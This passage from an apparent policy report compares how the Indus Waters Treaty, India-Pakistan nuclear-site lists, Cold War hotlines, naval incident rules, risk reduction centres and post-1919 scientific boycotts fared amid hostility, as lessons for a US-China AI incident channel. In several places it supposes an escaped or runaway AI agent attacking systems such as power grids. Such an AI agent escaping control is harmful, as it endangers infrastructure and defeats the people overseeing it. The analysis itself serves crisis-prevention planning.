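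The Zaporizhzhia team mainly looks for signs of an accident that would harm both sides, while the inspectors in Iran and Iraq were looking for weapons that the host might have wanted to keep. AI monitoring could involve either kind of inspection. A wartime observer who checked only that a dangerous system was contained would threaten the host less than one who counted chips or examined military models. After a gap in monitoring, inspectors could find it harder to rebuild the record for AI models than for uranium, because copying a model leaves no shortfall to measure.

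None of these conflicts was a war between two leading nuclear powers. Ukraine, Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the NPT allows the United States, Russia and China to keep theirs without full safeguards. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections because it had lost a war, and no one could impose such terms on the United States or China. Each could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce an inspector's findings. In a war between them, inspectors would need both governments' consent, and each would be hosting inspectors whose reports the other could use to attack it.

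## Agreements that lasted through the wars of India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several times since independence in 1947, and both have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998. They have also signed very different kinds of agreements, so their record shows how each kind fares between the same two enemies. The largest, a river-sharing treaty, lasted through three wars before India stopped carrying it out in April 2025. Some smaller ones, including a yearly exchange of lists of nuclear sites, continued after the two countries fought for four days that May.

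### How the treaty divides the rivers

The Indus and its main tributaries flow through Indian-held territory into Pakistan. In April 1948 India cut off canals that watered Pakistani fields, and the World Bank later brokered talks on a permanent settlement. The Indus Waters Treaty, signed in September 1960, gave each country whole rivers instead of a share of every river. India received the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi in the east, and Pakistan received the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab in the west. This gave Pakistan roughly 80% of the water, according to *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026).

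India may still use the western rivers for some irrigation and for run-of-river power plants, which rely on the natural flow and hold back little water. Pakistan worries that a large enough pond behind a plant's dam could let India control when water arrives downstream, so the two governments argue about the design of gates, spillways and ponds.

The Indus Waters Treaty set up a Permanent Indus Commission with one commissioner from each country, who must meet at least once a year. According to documents filed with the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers disputes between states, Pakistan is entitled to river data from India on request and to notice of Indian works that would interfere with the western rivers. It may also tour those rivers every five years and promptly visit any site it thinks necessary.

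If the commissioners can't settle a technical question, a neutral expert, who must be an engineer, decides it. A Court of Arbitration handles wider disputes. The first neutral expert, the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, ruled in 2007 on India's Baglihar dam. He accepted much of the design but required some changes, and India completed the dam.

### Through three wars

Neither India nor Pakistan renounced the Indus Waters Treaty during the wars of 1965 and 1971 or the 1999 fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir. India paid its 1965 instalment towards new canals and dams in Pakistan weeks after the fighting stopped.

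In the treaty's early years, the World Bank administered the construction fund, to which the United States, Britain and other donors contributed, so India would have angered its own lenders by breaking the agreement. The wars were also short. The 1971 war lasted 13 days, and India would have needed years to build dams that could hold back the western rivers.

The commission was working poorly well before India suspended the treaty. It last met in May 2022. According to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*, India had also asked several times to renegotiate the treaty, arguing that conditions had changed since the 1950s.

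### India's decision of April 2025

On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. India's air strikes on Pakistan began two weeks later, on 7 May. India therefore suspended the treaty to punish Pakistan before the fighting started, not as a result of the fighting.

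India has gained little water so far. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reported in late September 2026 that India could use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs. In *India-Pakistan Water Row*, Vatsa (2026) also thought large-scale storage or diversion was years away, although India now had more room to work on its projects. India began increasing reservoir capacity at two power projects in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

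Pakistan lost information much sooner. The commission is dormant and India has stopped sharing river data, according to Nepali Times' *India’s climate diplomacy and its rivers*. Pakistani officials have reported unusual changes in river flows. Without the data and tours, it is harder for them to tell whether weather or Indian dams caused the changes.

India still sent some warnings. When floods threatened in August 2025, its High Commission in Islamabad alerted the Pakistani government. Pakistan complained that India should have used the Indus commission. India gave up very little by sending the warning, and could do so without conceding that the treaty was in force.

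### What the tribunals decided

The two governments were already in two legal proceedings over India's Kishenganga and Ratle power plants. Pakistan wanted a Court of Arbitration to hear the dispute, while India wanted a neutral expert. The World Bank paused both requests in 2016 and let both proceed in 2022, according to The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*. India has since refused to take part in the arbitration, arguing that the treaty does not allow parallel proceedings on the same issues.

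India took part in the neutral expert's case, which it had started, until it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty and asked the expert, Michel Lino, to stop. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026), Lino refused in June 2025 because stopping would let one party decide alone when proceedings began and ended. India withdrew, writing that all the treaty's provisions were "inoperative". Lino held the next meeting in Vienna that November with only Pakistan present.

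The Court of Arbitration held in June 2025 that India's announcement did not limit its power to hear the case. On 31 August 2026 it ruled unanimously that the treaty "remains fully in force". The treaty has no clause allowing one country to suspend it, and the two governments can end it only through another treaty. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* reports that the judges found no settled legal meaning for "abeyance", so they asked whether India's decision could count as a suspension or termination.

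India did not appear, so the judges took its arguments from letters and public statements. The arguments cited sovereignty, terrorism, Pakistan's alleged breach of the treaty, population growth, climate change and armed conflict. Some of them match the grounds of material breach and changed circumstances in the general law of treaties. The court rejected them all. It also found that Pakistan had no duty to renegotiate but had shown signs of willingness to discuss changes anyway.

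The court also ordered India not to pour concrete for Ratle's dam wall and power intake above set levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, expected in July 2027. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the court refused two other requests from Pakistan, including one to order India back to full compliance before the ruling on the treaty's status.

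Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, welcomed the ruling as proof that one side cannot set aside a binding treaty. India's foreign ministry replied that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" over its sovereign decisions and that the rulings would not affect its projects (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). The rulings strengthen Pakistan's claim in any later settlement, but they have not brought back the data or the inspections.

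India and Pakistan had barely changed their positions by late November 2026. India's foreign ministry said on 20 November that there was "absolutely no change" in its position, according to India.com's *'Absolutely no change'*. Two days later, on a visit to Delhi, Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him, according to Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước*. Pakistan still says it would treat any attempt to block its water as an act of war.

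### The list of nuclear sites

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India might do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement took effect in January 1991 and covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January each government gives the other a list of these sites with their coordinates. Nobody inspects the sites or checks whether the lists are complete.

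India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in 1992 and have done so every year since, including in January 2000, after the Kargil war, and in January 2002, when their armies faced each other along the border. The 35th consecutive exchange took place on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025, according to the Hindi news site Lokmat News. The two governments handed over their lists simultaneously through diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad. They also exchanged lists of prisoners that day under a separate 2008 agreement, as Iran's state broadcaster reported from Islamabad.

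The fighting of May 2025 also tested the promise behind the lists. Indian weapons struck around Sargodha in Pakistan, near the Kirana Hills, a site with a history in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. India's air force denied at the time that it had hit the hills. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, said a loitering munition searching for radars might have come down there by accident, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026).

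If he is right, India did not break the agreement, which bans actions aimed at damaging a nuclear installation. The lists of installations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan had included the hills. But no Indian officer publicly acknowledged the possible accident for 15 months. The agreement does not provide for telling the other side about a stray weapon.

### Missile notices and the military hotline

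India and Pakistan agreed in October 2005 to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. The notice must come at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. The agreement also keeps test sites and impact areas away from the border. In March 2024 Pakistan said that India had announced a test of its Agni-V missile but missed the three-day deadline. The governments don't routinely publish these notices, so there is less evidence that this exchange survived the May 2025 conflict than there is for the exchange of nuclear lists.

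The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed one deep into Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan's military had made it public, and Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not told Pakistan immediately. The two armies had a working telephone line throughout. India's delay shows that a government may hesitate to admit an embarrassing accident even when it has a direct line to the country at risk.

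That hotline connects the directors general of military operations, the officers who run each army's operations. They have used it for decades, and in February 2021 they used it to renew a ceasefire along the line dividing Kashmir. It worked less well at the start of the 2025 fighting. India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to explain India's strikes of 7 May to his counterpart, who rebuffed him. Three days later Pakistan's director called Ghai, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon.

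President Donald Trump has claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insists that the two armies arranged it directly. American officials did talk to both governments. The hotline gave the officers a quick way to agree on a time to stop, but it doesn't explain why both governments were ready to stop. According to Chauhan, India approved further strikes on Sargodha even after Pakistan got in touch, because it wanted to strike last.

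### Why India cut the treaty and kept the rest

| | Indus Waters Treaty | Nuclear lists | Missile notices | Military hotline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for India, which accepts limits on its dams | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Intrusiveness | River data, dam designs and site visits | Locations, without checks | Timing and area of a test | Only what officers choose to say |
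| Outside role | World Bank, neutral expert, court | None | None | None |
| Use in war | Protects Pakistan's farms | Lowers the risk of a radioactive release | Small, since few tests take place | Arranging a ceasefire |
| Value as a punishment | High, and almost all of the harm falls on Pakistan | Low, since both sides lose | Low, since both sides lose | Low, since both sides lose |

The table supports the explanation that reciprocal exchanges survive when they take little effort, while an agreement that greatly benefits the enemy becomes a target. The repeated game between rivals can make this more precise. Suppose an agreement is worth *a* to one government and *b* to its enemy, and *k* again measures the government's hostility. The government gains by ending the agreement once *kb* is larger than *a*.

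If the river treaty is worth 2 points to India, mainly in reputation, and 10 to Pakistan, India gains by suspending it once *k* passes 0.2. If the nuclear lists are worth 2 points to each, neither side gains by stopping them until *k* passes 1, the point at which a country cares more about hurting its enemy than about its own safety. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same level of hostility can end one agreement and leave another in place.

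The model fits the earlier wars less neatly. The Indus Waters Treaty also gave Pakistan a large benefit in 1965, 1971 and 1999, yet India kept it. The model can account for this if India's stake, *a*, was larger then, when India depended more on foreign lenders and had fewer plans for the western rivers. India's growing wish to renegotiate suggests that the stake had shrunk by 2025. But this explanation came after the event, and the same facts would also fit a government that had become more willing to take risks.

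Arrangements that are easy to maintain do not always last either. In April 2025 India also expelled Pakistan's defence advisers and cancelled a regional visa scheme for Pakistanis, and Pakistan expelled India's advisers in return. Keeping military attachés in each other's capitals was reciprocal and took little effort, but expelling them let both governments show anger publicly while losing almost nothing, much as China did when it cancelled dormant talks in 2022. The exchanges that lasted were also easy to maintain, but losing them would have been dangerous because each helps prevent an accident or a misunderstanding that would hurt both countries.

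### What one pair of countries can prove

Comparing agreements between the same two enemies rules out some explanations, such as differences in hostility or military strength between pairs of countries. It can also disprove general claims. For example, war did not automatically end agreements between India and Pakistan, and the only one of the four with outside guarantors failed despite having them.

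The comparison can't show which feature of the treaty made it vulnerable, because India has suspended it only once and the treaty differed from the other three agreements in several ways. It was the most expensive, the most intrusive, the most dependent on outsiders and the most valuable to the enemy. It was also the oldest, so it had the most time to become a grievance.

Both countries also kept their wars short. Kargil, the longest since 1960, lasted less than three months. India lies upstream, so Pakistan could not retaliate by withholding water. Relations between the United States and China over AI are only partly like this. Access to American chips is a one-sided benefit that Washington could withhold, much as India withheld river data, while an incident channel would protect both countries, as the nuclear lists protect India and Pakistan. By that comparison, the two governments would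 be less likely to cancel the channel if they kept it separate from any bargain over chips.

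## Hotlines and incidents-at-sea agreements in real crises

The incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would let each government admit an accident to its main rival. The United States and the Soviet Union set up several lines for this purpose during the Cold War and used them when their forces were close to fighting. The United States and China also have arrangements for avoiding accidents, but after a mid-air collision in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer American calls.

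### The Washington-Moscow link

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. The two governments agreed on one in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. It was a teletype, which printed typed messages at the other end, and not the red telephone of legend. The negotiators preferred text because they feared a phone call could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations, as Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*.

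Hotline messages travelled by cable, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. At the Pentagon, teams worked eight-hour shifts. Each team had one person to look after the equipment and an officer fluent in Russian, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. Barbara Maranzani, writing for the History channel, reports that operators have tested the line every hour since 1963.

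American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Moscow backed the Arab states and Washington was close to Israel. Over six days the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages.

The Washington–Moscow hotline worked best on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that the American forces heading to the scene were only going to investigate. Kosygin, who first learned of the attack from this message, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had. An AI incident channel would likewise let a government explain an alarming action before a rival misread it.

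Two days later, with Israel still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire, Kosygin warned Johnson over the hotline that the Soviet Union might take action, "including military", if the United States did not stop Israel. The Americans made no counter-threat on the hotline and replied that Israel had accepted the ceasefire, but Johnson also ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the fighting. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the war ended that day. Simon and Simon conclude that Kosygin's ultimatum made a clash between the superpowers more likely, and that a level-headed American response was the main reason the crisis ended well.

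They also found that the hotline was faster than the governments using it. On 6 June Kosygin's message left Moscow about ten hours after Soviet leaders had apparently settled its contents. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders' exchange had overtaken his inquiry before he could report back. An AI alert could cause the same problem if it reached a head of state before engineers knew what had happened.

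### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and the superpowers again arranged a ceasefire that did not hold. On 23 October Brezhnev (1973), in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, accused Israel of "treachery" and asked for joint action. His letter arrived in Washington over the hotline at 12:36 p.m., and President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes later. Nixon wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but he promised to insist that Israel respect it.

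This exchange did not prevent a more dangerous one the next day. At 10 p.m. the White House received *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), in which Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider acting alone. He sent the message through ordinary diplomatic channels, which by then were faster than the hotline. Nixon later called the message a "scarcely veiled threat". American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness, and Brezhnev waited about eight hours for an answer.

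Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, argues from newly declassified documents that the episode was a case of bad crisis management rather than a Soviet attempt to undermine American influence. If he is right, each side misread the other a day and a half after their leaders had exchanged messages within the hour. Nixon and Brezhnev used the hotline again on 26 and 27 October, as the fighting wound down. In his *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to keep cooperating on the ceasefire.

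### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the 1960s, US and Soviet naval ships and aircraft trailed each other around the world, sometimes at very close range, and several collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and in May 1972 the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *Incidents at Sea Agreements*.

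The agreement required commanders to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and to stop aggressive behaviour at close quarters. They could no longer simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Crews also received a set of flag signals for announcing their next moves, so they did not need a common language. The agreement depended on the self-control of individual captains, according to a paper from JIIA, a Japanese research institute. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail.

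Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. The first meeting opened in Washington on 14 May 1973 (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). Eight days later the two governments signed a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

That autumn's war was the agreement's first serious test. By the end of October the Soviet navy had more than 90 ships and submarines in the Mediterranean, facing about 60 American ones, and Soviet crews were practising attacks on American aircraft carriers. No serious collision occurred, but the agreement deserves only part of the credit because the captains had strong reasons of their own to be careful.

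John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down", according to FAS. That year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published a study of the incidents-at-sea agreement, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. The decline is good evidence that the rules helped, but relations between the superpowers also improved in the early 1970s, so the two causes are hard to separate.

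The yearly reviews are stronger evidence because they continued after relations worsened. American officials counted six Soviet violations in the Barents Sea between 11 and 18 April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and two more before the end of the month. The US Navy protested through the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and its chief considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Officers nevertheless kept up the annual meetings through the 1980s. The meetings let each navy complain about the other, so a navy with a grievance would have lost a chance to raise it by cancelling.

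The incidents-at-sea agreement applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing off Crimea. The United States claimed a right of innocent passage there, which the Soviet Union denied. The agreement's rules could prevent accidents, but both governments had sent their ships to contest a border.

### Centres that never close

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted centres where the two sides would also discuss nuclear doctrine and manage crises. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), Soviet negotiators insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters, and the centres became a relay for notices that other agreements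 required.

The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres get a great deal of practice from exchanging routine arms-control notices. In 2022 the American centre sent Russia 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891. Staff translate each message, pass it to the agencies concerned, and test the line with a human operator every two hours. Negotiators settle the format of each notice in advance, so staff do not need a minister's approval for each one. Since 2013 the two countries have also used the centres for messages about cyber incidents, the closest precedent for AI alerts.

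On 11 September 2001 the centre had to send a message that no treaty covered. The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, and the hijacked plane that hit the Pentagon had cut the normal military link with Moscow, according to TIME. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told the centre to inform Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day, and he offered help, so Moscow may have needed little reassurance. But the centre got the message through when the normal link had failed.

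Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on alert. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry before the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A warning about an escaped AI agent could likewise fail to get from a foreign ministry to the engineers who defend a power grid.

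The centres also stayed open during the war in Ukraine, with operators exchanging test messages several times a day. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she is not a neutral judge of such arrangements. But she and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental escalation.

### Lines between armies in Syria and Ukraine

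American and Russian officers have also set up lines for particular wars. When Russia began bombing in Syria in 2015, American aircraft were already flying there, and in October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on air safety. Officers at an American base in Qatar and a Russian one in Syria then spoke regularly to keep their aircraft apart. In April 2017 the Americans used the line to warn Russia before firing missiles at a Syrian airfield. Russia announced it was suspending the memorandum in protest, but contacts resumed within weeks.

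In February 2018, several hundred fighters on the Syrian government's side, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a position where American troops were stationed. American officers called the Russian military on a hotline, and the Russians answered that the fighters were not theirs. The Americans then killed many of the fighters from the air. The hotline kept the two armies from fighting each other, but this depended on Moscow disowning the attackers. A government that received a call about a hostile AI agent could give the same answer, honestly or not, and the caller would have to decide quickly whether to believe it.

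In March 2022 the two militaries opened another line, between Russia's defence ministry and the US European Command in Germany, to prevent a clash over Ukraine. Both sides tested it regularly, but by late November American officials said they had used it only once for anything of substance, to express concern about Russian operations near Ukrainian infrastructure.

### The calls China did not answer

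In January 1998, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Unlike the Soviet-American agreement, it provided only for meetings and set no manoeuvring rules or signals.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held all 24 of them for 11 days. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours without getting an answer. China released the crew after the US ambassador delivered a letter expressing regret, and in September the two militaries discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement.

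Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the silence may have occurred because the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant oversight from senior officials. If only the top leadership could say whose fault the collision was, a junior officer had good reason not to answer the phone.

Beijing also objects to such arrangements on principle. The United States flies and sails near China far more often than China does near the United States. Rules and hotlines make collisions less likely, so in Beijing's view they make it easier for Washington to continue. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared these measures to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. In a paper on nuclear risks in August 2023, China insisted that preventing crises must come before controlling them, and rejected "the hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation" and calling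 for less risk at the same time.

The objection has some force. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies followed each other across the oceans, so both countries gained from safer encounters. In 2001 China had little to gain from making American patrols safer. But the argument weakens as China's navy operates farther from home, and pilots still risk colliding in the meantime.

Some Americans oppose a stronger agreement for other reasons. A critic quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* considers the Soviet model a Cold War relic, doubts that China would keep its word, and thinks existing international collision rules are enough. But Jones (2019), a US naval officer, wants both governments to sign a new version of the 1998 agreement at executive level.

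The United States and China have a telephone link between their defence ministries and, since 2014, rules for encounters between ships. China still cancelled military channels in 2022 and declined a call during the balloon dispute of 2023.

### What an AI incident channel would need

| Line | Who staffs it | Who can reply | Routine use | Interest in answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Shifts of operators and translators | Only the leaders | Hourly tests | Both fear nuclear war |
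| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Ships' crews and naval attachés | Captains, within agreed rules | Daily at sea, with a yearly review | Both navies are at risk |
| Risk reduction centres | Round-the-clock staff | Staff, for notices in agreed formats | Thousands of notices a year | Both want launches read correctly |
| Syria air-safety line | Officers at two bases | Those officers | Regular calls | Both have aircraft there |
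| American calls to China, 2001 | Officials outside any shared duty system | Apparently only senior leaders | Very little | China saw little to gain |

The 1963 hotline needed only translators and technicians, because leaders wrote the messages. An AI channel would also need engineers who could tell a runaway AI agent from an ordinary hacker. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, suggested to VOA that these staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

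Duty officers would need authority to send a first notice and acknowledge one without asking their president. Otherwise messages would go unanswered as they did in 2001, and software can do far more damage in 12 hours than a disabled aircraft on a runway. A short message giving the time, the affected systems and a way to block the agent would not commit either government to a position on blame. Beijing may find it hard to delegate even this much. ECFR recommends that China set up its own risk reduction centre, which would also give Chinese officials practice in answering rivals without waiting for instructions.

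Regular message traffic is harder to arrange. The American risk reduction centre recorded only 12 service and miscellaneous messages in 2022, compared with more than 2,000 under New START alone. Officers who handle thousands of routine notices know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. Serious AI accidents are too rare to provide this practice, so the two sides would have to send test alerts or exchange reports on minor incidents.

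China's seat-belt argument could easily return. If American companies run the most powerful agents, Beijing may suspect that an alert system mainly lets them take more risks and apologise afterwards. Washington could respond by attaching duties to each alert, such as shutting down the agent involved and later reporting the cause. It would also help if Chinese agents caused some of the accidents, since each government would then need the other's patience.

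Triolo argues that a channel can last through tension only if the two sides protect sensitive information. This is difficult because a useful warning may reveal which security flaw an agent exploited, and the recipient's own hackers could then use the flaw. The fixed formats of the risk reduction centres partly solve this, because each side knows in advance exactly what it will have to disclose. Limited secrecy can also be enough, as it was in the 1967 war, when Moscow publicly revealed that the leaders were using the hotline but kept the messages private, and both men went on writing.

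### Contact and restraint

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in the Cold War in which either superpower used the hotline in a crisis or emergency. None led to war between the superpowers, but neither did the crises over Berlin and Cuba, which the two governments resolved before the hotline existed. Leaders who use a hotline usually already want to avoid war, so the peaceful outcomes may be due more to that desire than to the hotline.

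It is also hard to tell how much each message contributed. In June 1967 Johnson was moving a fleet while he wrote to Kosygin, and Israel had nearly achieved its military aims. Either of these could explain why the fighting stopped without Soviet intervention. If American and Chinese officials exchange an AI alert and no conflict follows, that will show that the channel worked, but not that the alert prevented an escalation. For that, historians would need evidence that the recipient had been preparing to retaliate and changed course because of the message.

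## Scientists in wartime: boycotts from 1919 to the present and Cold War channels

Officials staffed most of the hotlines and risk reduction centres, but scientists have also kept channels open between hostile states, and sometimes closed them. After the First World War, academies in the victorious countries shut German researchers out of international science for seven years. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists kept meeting through several crises, and in 1986 a group of Americans set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. AI researchers in the United States and China now hold dialogues, but both governments are making it harder for them to travel.

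### How the Allies shut out German science

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto that denied German war crimes in Belgium and praised the German army. Most of the signatories refused to retract it after the war, according to Reinbothe's *Languages and Politics of International Scientific Communication in Central Eastern Europe* (2010). The historian Robert Fox describes how delegates from twelve Allied nations met in London, Paris and Brussels between October 1918 and July 1919 and founded the International Research Council to run international science without the defeated powers.

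The Council's bans covered almost everything scientists did across borders. According to Schroeder-Gudehus in *Vorausgeschickt*, researchers from the defeated countries could not join the Council's bodies, give guest lectures, attend congresses, publish in the journals or subscribe to them. The Council also set up a union for each discipline to replace the prewar societies and required it to enforce the same rules. Academies in neutral countries soon joined, which left the excluded scientists with few alternatives.

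The founders of the new bodies accused leading Germans of having destroyed ethical standards and mutual respect among the world's scientists, and said that expelling German science was the only way to restore them. Reinbothe writes that they also wanted to stop German scientists from regaining their prewar dominance. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The new bodies used only French and English.

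Enforcement soon weakened. The ban on Germans covered every international conference in 1919, about 60% of them in 1921 and about half in 1925, according to Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). Some scientists resisted from the start. Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace* reports that the founders of the international physics union informally agreed to keep it mostly dormant until Germans could join.

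The neutral countries pushed for repeal of the ban, but the Allied majority rejected their proposal in 1922. In 1925 Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands tried again, with support from the United States, Britain and several others. France, Belgium, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Egypt and Morocco voted against, and the motion fell short of the large majority needed to change the statutes. The Council finally lifted the ban at a special session in June 1926. By then Germany had settled its western borders in the Locarno treaties and was about to join the League of Nations, so the ban ended only after diplomatic relations had improved.

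Many German scientists then stayed away. Since the defeat, they had come to see science as their country's last source of power, and some had organised a "counter-boycott" and demanded recognition. The German academies declined the Council's invitation, and they still refused to join after it became less centralised in 1931. Individual scientists were more willing to take part. Some German mathematicians urged their colleagues to avoid the 1928 world congress in Bologna, but David Hilbert, the most famous German mathematician, went and gave the opening address. Germany sent 106 delegates, more than any other country except Italy.

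The boycott did little to restore mutual respect. It angered German scientists, and the two sides kept trading insults for years. It did more to weaken German as an international scientific language, a decline that *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* describes as enduring.

### What the lost exchange did to research

The war and the boycott cut scientists off from work done on the other side. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days after publication to reach Harvard's library before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in 1923. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

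To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues digitised more than 60,000 records of university professors around the world from 1900 and 1914, and combined them with papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, Nobel Prize nominations and the text of 2.5 million American patents.

They first checked whether scientists had lost touch with enemy research. After 1914 the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to work from scientists' home countries. Scientists went on citing enemy research from before the war at the usual rate, which suggests they stopped citing newer work because they didn't know about it, rather than out of spite. The fall was somewhat larger among Allied scientists, so the boycott also cut off the people who imposed it.

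The harder problem was to separate the loss of foreign research from everything else that war does to science. Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of the citations that American biochemists made to frontier research went to the enemy camp, mainly Germany. For American biologists the figure was only 6%. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so a larger fall among the biochemists probably came from losing German work. In simplified form, the calculation is

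output = β₁ × (reliance on enemy frontier × after 1914) + β₂ × (reliance on allied frontier × after 1914) + controls.

Reliance is the share of a field's prewar citations that went to the top 1% of research in each camp. "After 1914" equals 1 in years after 1914 and 0 before. The controls remove differences between scientists, years and career stages. Output is the number of papers each scientist published in the leading journals, in standard deviations. The data cover 8,734 scientists.

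The estimate for β₁ was −1.73 (standard error 0.64), so a field whose share of citations to the enemy's best research had been 10 percentage points higher lost about 0.17 standard deviations of output a year. By this estimate, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers than they would have if they had relied on home research as much as the biologists did. Italian physicists were among the most dependent on enemy research, and their output fell by 55% compared with that of a field that had relied only on its own country's frontier research.

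Losing access to the best research mattered most. When Iaria and colleagues widened their definition of frontier research from the top 1% to the top 3%, the estimated effect fell by more than half. Scientists who had been more productive than average lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the rest. Dependent fields also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

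These estimates measure how much more one group lost than another, not how much science lost in total. They also treat the war and the boycott as one shock, so they can't isolate the boycott's effect. Losing contact with allied countries seems to have hurt about half as much as losing contact with enemies, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the two effects are not clearly different (p = 0.136). The study is strongest against the objection that war disrupts science anyway, because its results held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for war deaths and left out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons.

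### CERN's break with Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had formal agreements with Soviet and then Russian institutions from 1967. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's governing council suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 the council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement when it expired on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). These agreements renew automatically every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. CERN let this one run to the end of its term, so the break took 33 months.

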